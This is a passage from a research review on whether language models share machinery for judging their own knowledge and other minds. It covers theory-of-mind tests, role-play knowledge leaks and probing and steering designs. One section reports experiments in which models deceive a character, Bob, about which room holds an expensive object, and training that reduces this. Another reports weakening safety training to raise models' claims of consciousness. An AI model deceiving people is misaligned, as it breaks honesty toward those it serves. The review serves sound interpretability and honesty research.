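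Less familiar stories give a different result. In one story from *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops beside an injured person out of Mark's sight. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call 911. People chose correctly on 92% of such questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 23 points lower, and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. Guessing would give 50%. Models seem to have used facts that the characters couldn't know, though some may have been predicting how the story would continue, since writers rarely introduce an injured person for no reason.

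Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured such leaks while models spoke as characters. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were discussing. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, so that lucky guesses cancel out:

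net use = (share of replies naming the scene's own fact) − (share naming the twin's fact)

If a character always guessed "the warehouse", it would score +1 in this scene and −1 in the twin, for an average of zero. Across 11 open-weight models, net use averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. In a separate test, most of the models correctly identified what the character could hear and understand. For foreign speech, net use was still 68 points in the scenes where they got this right. A model can therefore correctly identify what a character knows but fail to use that information when it speaks as the character, so its success at mindreading depends on how researchers test it.

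Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked anything in the main tests, but whether a model leaked could depend on small details. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised net use in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, from 0 to 62 points.

These leaks may not come from models projecting their own minds onto a character. When Zhang had the open-weight models write the character's line as the scene's author rather than as the character, net use was only about 6 points lower. Zhang suggests that models learn from fiction to write with the whole scene in view, because authors often translate foreign speech for the reader. The hidden fact was also in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models project knowledge stored from training.

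In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models estimate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college-admission tests, then compared the estimates with real test-takers' results. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.28, and GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). Stronger models tended to underestimate the difficulty, as one would expect if they were projecting their own ability onto students.

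To see whether the models were doing this, Li and colleagues also worked out how hard each question was for the models themselves. They treated the models as a group of students and used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − βᵢ))

θₘ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of being right. This measure of difficulty matched students' results even less well than the models' estimates did, so the estimates must include some information about students that the models' own successes and failures don't provide. The estimates were also almost useless for predicting which questions a model would get wrong itself, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

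That counts against Goldman's account of how models judge students, because a model that used its own recall as a guide should rate questions as hard for students when it finds them hard itself. The evidence is limited, though, because the models saw the correct answer when they estimated difficulty, which may have made it hard for them to tell whether they would have known it.

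## Whether changing one changes the other

Comparisons between models are weak evidence of shared machinery, because capable models do most things well and because nearly every model may score at chance on one of the tasks, as in Ackerman's game. Changing a single model avoids both problems. If researchers alter how a model judges itself and its judgements about others change too, differences in capability between models can't be the cause.

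An intervention that changes both abilities doesn't prove that they share machinery. Training that made a model more negative in its judgements about everything would change how it judged itself and others even if the two had separate machinery, so researchers also need to test a third task on which performance shouldn't change. A change in only one ability doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, either.

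### The model's own thoughts or Sam's

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on the same sentences presented either as the model's own replies or as somebody else's thoughts. The sentences were brief reactions to everyday events, and each expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. For example, someone who believes they are incapable might react to a late bus by thinking that they can't even plan a journey.

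In one version, the model gave these reactions as its own replies to a counsellor. In a second, the prompt described what had happened to a person called Sam, and the same sentences followed the words "Sam thought". A third presented them as the model's record of its own thoughts, and a fourth as sample answers on a therapy worksheet. For each version, the researchers trained 18 copies of each of three models, one for every combination of six beliefs and three random seeds.

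They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The main results cover 60 items of kinds that the training had not included, such as what the person would do next or why the event had happened. Before training, the models chose each belief on 16.7% of items on average. The table shows how many percentage points training added to that rate when the questions were about the model itself.

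| How training presented the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Learning the thoughts as Sam's therefore changed the models' views of themselves 75% to 81% as much as learning them as their own. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies. Grammatical person doesn't explain the difference, because the first-person thought record had less effect than the third-person sentences about Sam.

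To look for transfer in the other direction, they rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam. In every version, the shifts for the model and for Sam differed by at most 2.4 points. Training on the model's own replies must therefore have moved its judgements about Sam by at least 16.5 points in all three models. Most of the change applied to both, but a small part depended on whose thoughts the model had learned. The researchers measured that part as

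interaction = (shift for Sam − shift for itself, after training on Sam's thoughts) − (shift for Sam − shift for itself, after training on its own replies)

Training's effects on the two targets differed by 3.8 points in Llama, 2.3 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma. All three differences were statistically significant.

Judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by about as much as judgements about Sam, so this result is weaker evidence for a shared representation of what a person is like than it looks. The models had apparently learned something that they applied to anyone, and it may have been little more than a preference for certain sentences. A model that has become more likely to produce a despondent sentence in any context will also choose it for Sam. To check how far the choices depended on the situation, the researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt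 "Say something" and subtracted this from its score. In Llama, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others that were equally positive or negative.

It would help to also ask the models about something without a mind, such as a printer. If training on feelings of incapacity also made them expect the printer to jam, the change would not be specific to minds, let alone to the self. The "self" in this experiment was also partly a character, because the instructions told the model it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers replaced these instructions with a standard assistant prompt or removed them, the shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its earlier size.

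Wu and colleagues gave models trained on incapable or capable replies multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without this option, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In Qwen, the averages were 20.3% and 3.6%. The training had changed how often the model claimed not to know while leaving its knowledge about the same.

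The researchers report this result only for models trained on their own replies. The most relevant comparison would be with models trained on Sam's thoughts. If learning that Sam feels incapable made a model decline questions it could answer, a change in how it represents someone else would have changed its assessment of its own knowledge. Researchers could also ask the model whether Sam would know the answers.

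*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants also absorb traits from human characters in stories who resemble them, and more so when the resemblance is closer. But sharing a trait, such as a preference or a way of speaking, doesn't show that an assistant works out what it knows in the same way it works out what others know.

### Claims to have a mind

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, changed what models said about their own minds and checked whether their mindreading changed too. They weakened the effects of safety training in two small Gemma 2 models and one small Llama 3 model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models then rated themselves 2.1 points higher for consciousness, 1.8 higher for sentience and 2.9 higher for agency, among other traits.

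Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two can be separated. But the 4.2-point drop was close to significant (p = 0.063), so the tests don't rule out a modest loss.

The experiment separates mindreading from a model's claims about its own nature, but it doesn't test the link between mindreading and metacognition. Claiming to be conscious is different from judging what one knows. A model could deny having any experiences and still identify exactly which composers' birth years it can recall.

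The intervention also raised the models' ratings of other things' minds, by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for technology such as robots and cars, and 1.6 for animals. Kim and colleagues note that models answered similarly when asked whether they were conscious and whether chatbots were. The models' views of their own minds and of other minds therefore changed together, as they would if a model described itself by applying its general view of chatbots. Their judgments about which things have minds changed separately from their ability to work out what a particular mind believes.

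The researchers also compared Llama 3's internal representations before and after the training that made it an assistant. That training reduced the cosine similarity between a direction for attributing minds and a direction associated with safety by 0.167, but barely changed the theory-of-mind direction's similarity to the safety direction (+0.001). The mind-attribution direction came from answers about robots, animals, natural things and chatbots, so it doesn't specifically concern the model itself.

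This analysis also did not compare mind attribution with theory of mind directly. In the final layer of the assistant version, the mind-attribution direction was at 122° to the safety direction, and the theory-of-mind direction was at 77°. Those measurements are consistent with any angle from 45° to 161° between mind attribution and theory of mind. At 45°, their cosine similarity would be 0.71, so the two abilities could overlap considerably even though they relate differently to safety training.

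### Making self and other more alike

An older method tried to create a shared representation instead of looking for one. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy, which links it to overlap between the brain's responses to one's own pain and to other people's. They trained models on pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. Training reduced the difference between the activations for the two prompts at one layer:

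loss = (1/n) × Σⱼ (aⱼ(self) − aⱼ(other))²

Here aⱼ is the j-th of n activations. The loss is zero if the model's activations at that layer are the same for both prompts.

In the main test, a model is told which room holds an expensive object and which holds a cheap one. Its goal is to get the expensive object, but it has to recommend a room to Bob, who wants the same object. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Training lowered the rate of deception from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma-2-27B and from 100% to 2.7% in the 78-billion-parameter CalmeRys. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

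These results have a simpler explanation than honesty. A model suggesting a room to itself should pick the one with the object it wants. If training makes it treat Bob's case the same way, it will name that room to Bob, which is also the honest answer. A scenario in which Bob asks for the cheap object would distinguish honesty from a habit of naming the room with the expensive object. The training did carry over to a treasure hunt story in the two larger models, whose deception rate fell from about 100% to zero, but Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time.

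It is also uncertain whether greater overlap caused the change. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure of the distance between self and other did not change (0.527 before and after). They then measured the attention layers instead and found that the distance fell from 11 to 7.67.

The most useful result on shared machinery comes from a control in which the researchers told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. After training, Mistral and Gemma were still always right, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. The training changed what the models told Bob but left this simple kind of belief tracking almost intact. Carauleanu and colleagues did not test whether the models had become better or worse at judging their own knowledge. Even if they had tested this, overlap created by the training would not show that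 the models had used the same machinery for their own and others' knowledge beforehand.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the deception results. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have correctly located the representations of self and other. This is a serious problem because activations for "you" and "Bob" could differ because of grammar or the expected reply, rather than how the model represents minds. *VALCON* (2026) adapts the method to models that both write answers and judge them. In three comparisons, the adapted method reduced the distance between a model's activations in the two roles by 53%, 37% and 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 33% in the second comparison and increased it by about 10% in the other two. *VALCON* describes the added benefit over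 ordinary fine-tuning as dependent on the model.

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, mixed self and other more directly by letting one copy of a model read another copy's internal record of the text it had processed. Each copy had private instructions for choosing a delivery service, so one might have to put speed first and the other reliability. When Xu asked the receiving copy which priority it had been given at the start, it named its partner's in about 49% of answers, both in Qwen3-4B and in Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without access to the partner's record, or when the partner's information arrived as a signed text message.

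The receiver apparently kept no record of which priority belonged to which copy, since a model that ignored this would also be wrong about half the time. It also confused the two copies' instructions about a bystander called Robin. When those instructions disagreed about Robin's priority, the receiver gave the partner's version in about half of its answers.

Xu then moved the partner's record to positions just before the receiver's own text. In Qwen, this cut the error from 49% to 5%, but in Llama only to 43%. The models also named the partner's priority correctly less often than before, though they should have improved if the move had helped them tell whose priority was whose. The move had weakened the same information in answers about both self and other, as one would expect if both kinds of answer draw on a common store. But the information came from instructions the model had read, so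 the result doesn't show how a model judges what it can recall from training.

### Crossing the model's knowledge with Sally's

A direct test would change what a model can recall without changing what a character knows, and vice versa. No published study appears to have done this, but the film stories suggested earlier as a test for probes could be extended to do it.

In that design, each film appears in one story where Sally knows who directed it and another where she doesn't. Researchers would ask the model many times who directed each film and keep the films it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The stories should only imply what Sally knows, for instance by saying that she worked on the set or left before the credits, because a probe could otherwise detect words such as "know" and "ignorant" instead of whether Sally knows.

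Next, they would train a probe on questions about the films that don't mention Sally, to distinguish the ones the model can answer from the ones it can't. They would then apply the probe while the model judges whether Sally knows the director. The table shows invented examples of the probe's output, on a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 1 ("knows").

| Can the model recall the director? | Does Sally know? | Probe output if the representation is shared | Probe output if it is separate |
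|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the model represents its own knowledge and Sally's in the same way, the probe tracks the knowledge of whoever the question is about, but if the representations are separate, it tracks only the model's own. These outcomes differ clearly only in the two middle rows, where Sally's knowledge differs from the model's, so a test in which Sally always knew what the model knew could barely tell them apart. Each film appears in both kinds of story, so a film's obscurity can't explain a difference between the two kinds.

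The reverse test trains a probe on Sally's knowledge and tries it on the plain questions. The training stories should include equal numbers of films that the model can and can't recall. The plain questions should come from the disagreement subset, so that obscurity can't explain the result.

A third set of stories would serve as a non-mental control by replacing Sally with an archive's catalogue, whose entry for the film either lists the director or leaves that line blank. A catalogue is a better control here than a photograph because, like Sally, it lacks the information rather than holding an outdated version of it. If a probe trained on the model's own knowledge responded as strongly to the blank line as to Sally's ignorance, the shared representation would be of missing information in general.

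Parts of this experiment already exist. For the model's own knowledge, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model knows about a person or thing, and found that they worked best just before the middle layers. For characters, Sturgeon and colleagues sorted claims by both whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted them. When a model played such a figure, the truth probe's scores fell less for false claims the figure believed than for false claims the figure would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters when the researchers used only a prompt. A probe trained on plain facts can therefore carry some trace of a character's point of view, although it measures whether a claim is true rather than who knows it.

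The second half of the test is steering, because even successful probes would not show whether the model uses the information they detect. Steering can change a model's stated confidence, and directions derived from photographs and code can change its answers about beliefs. In this test, researchers would find one direction by comparing cases where Sally knows something with cases where she doesn't, and another by comparing the catalogue's complete and blank entries. They would add each direction in turn to the model's activations while the model says whether it knows a film's director. They would also weaken the model's own recall signal and ask whether the model and Sally each know the answer. The stories used here would not reveal whether Sally knows. One might say only that she often goes to the cinema.

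Each account predicts a different pattern. The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage-point rise in "doesn't know" verdicts, minus the effect of a random direction of the same size.

| Account | Recall weakened, asked about itself | Recall weakened, asked about Sally | Sally's direction added, asked about itself | Catalogue's direction added, asked about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
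| Parity | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Dedicated monitor | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Introspection first | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| One mechanism, private evidence | 40 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| General machinery | 40 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

On the parity account, a model judges its own knowledge from public evidence, such as how famous a film is, so weakening its recall should barely affect what it says it knows. If introspection comes first, weakening recall should lower the model's estimates of both what it knows and what Sally knows. The last row covers the possibility that the recall signal feeds a general process for registering missing information, whether the model, Sally or the catalogue lacks it.

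Real results would be less tidy, so it helps to express each effect as a share of what the target's own direction achieves:

transfer = (effect of the other direction − effect of a random direction) / (effect of the target's own direction − effect of a random direction)

Suppose Sally's direction raises the model's "I don't know" verdicts by 30 points, the direction from the model's own ignorance raises them by 45, and a random direction raises them by 5. Subtracting the random direction's effect from the other two gives a transfer of 25/40, or about 0.63. Steele and colleagues used similar ratios, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect. In models without assistant training, directions for beliefs stated in the story also controlled beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw, with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. Transfer between the switches that select a character's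 belief or reality was at most 0.28.

Half of the questions should ask whether someone is unaware of the director, which reverses the right answer, because a direction might just make the words "doesn't know" more likely. The changes should stay within the normal range of activations, since Che and Li found that some features affect refusals only when researchers push them beyond it. Researchers should also test how the model answers the film questions themselves. If adding Sally's direction made it unable to name directors it could name before, a rise in "I don't know" would accurately report lost knowledge. The model should have to act on what Sally knows as well as describe it, because Zhang found that models can correctly state what a character could hear and then let the character use information it couldn't have heard.

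The result could depend on which layer researchers steer. Judgements from separate mechanisms could have similar representations in the late layers, so steering one there could change the other even if the model had a dedicated monitor for its own knowledge. Steering earlier, where the model is still computing who knows what, would be a better test, but researchers would first have to find that stage for both kinds of judgement. They would also need to compare against a second model to check that the recall signal is private.
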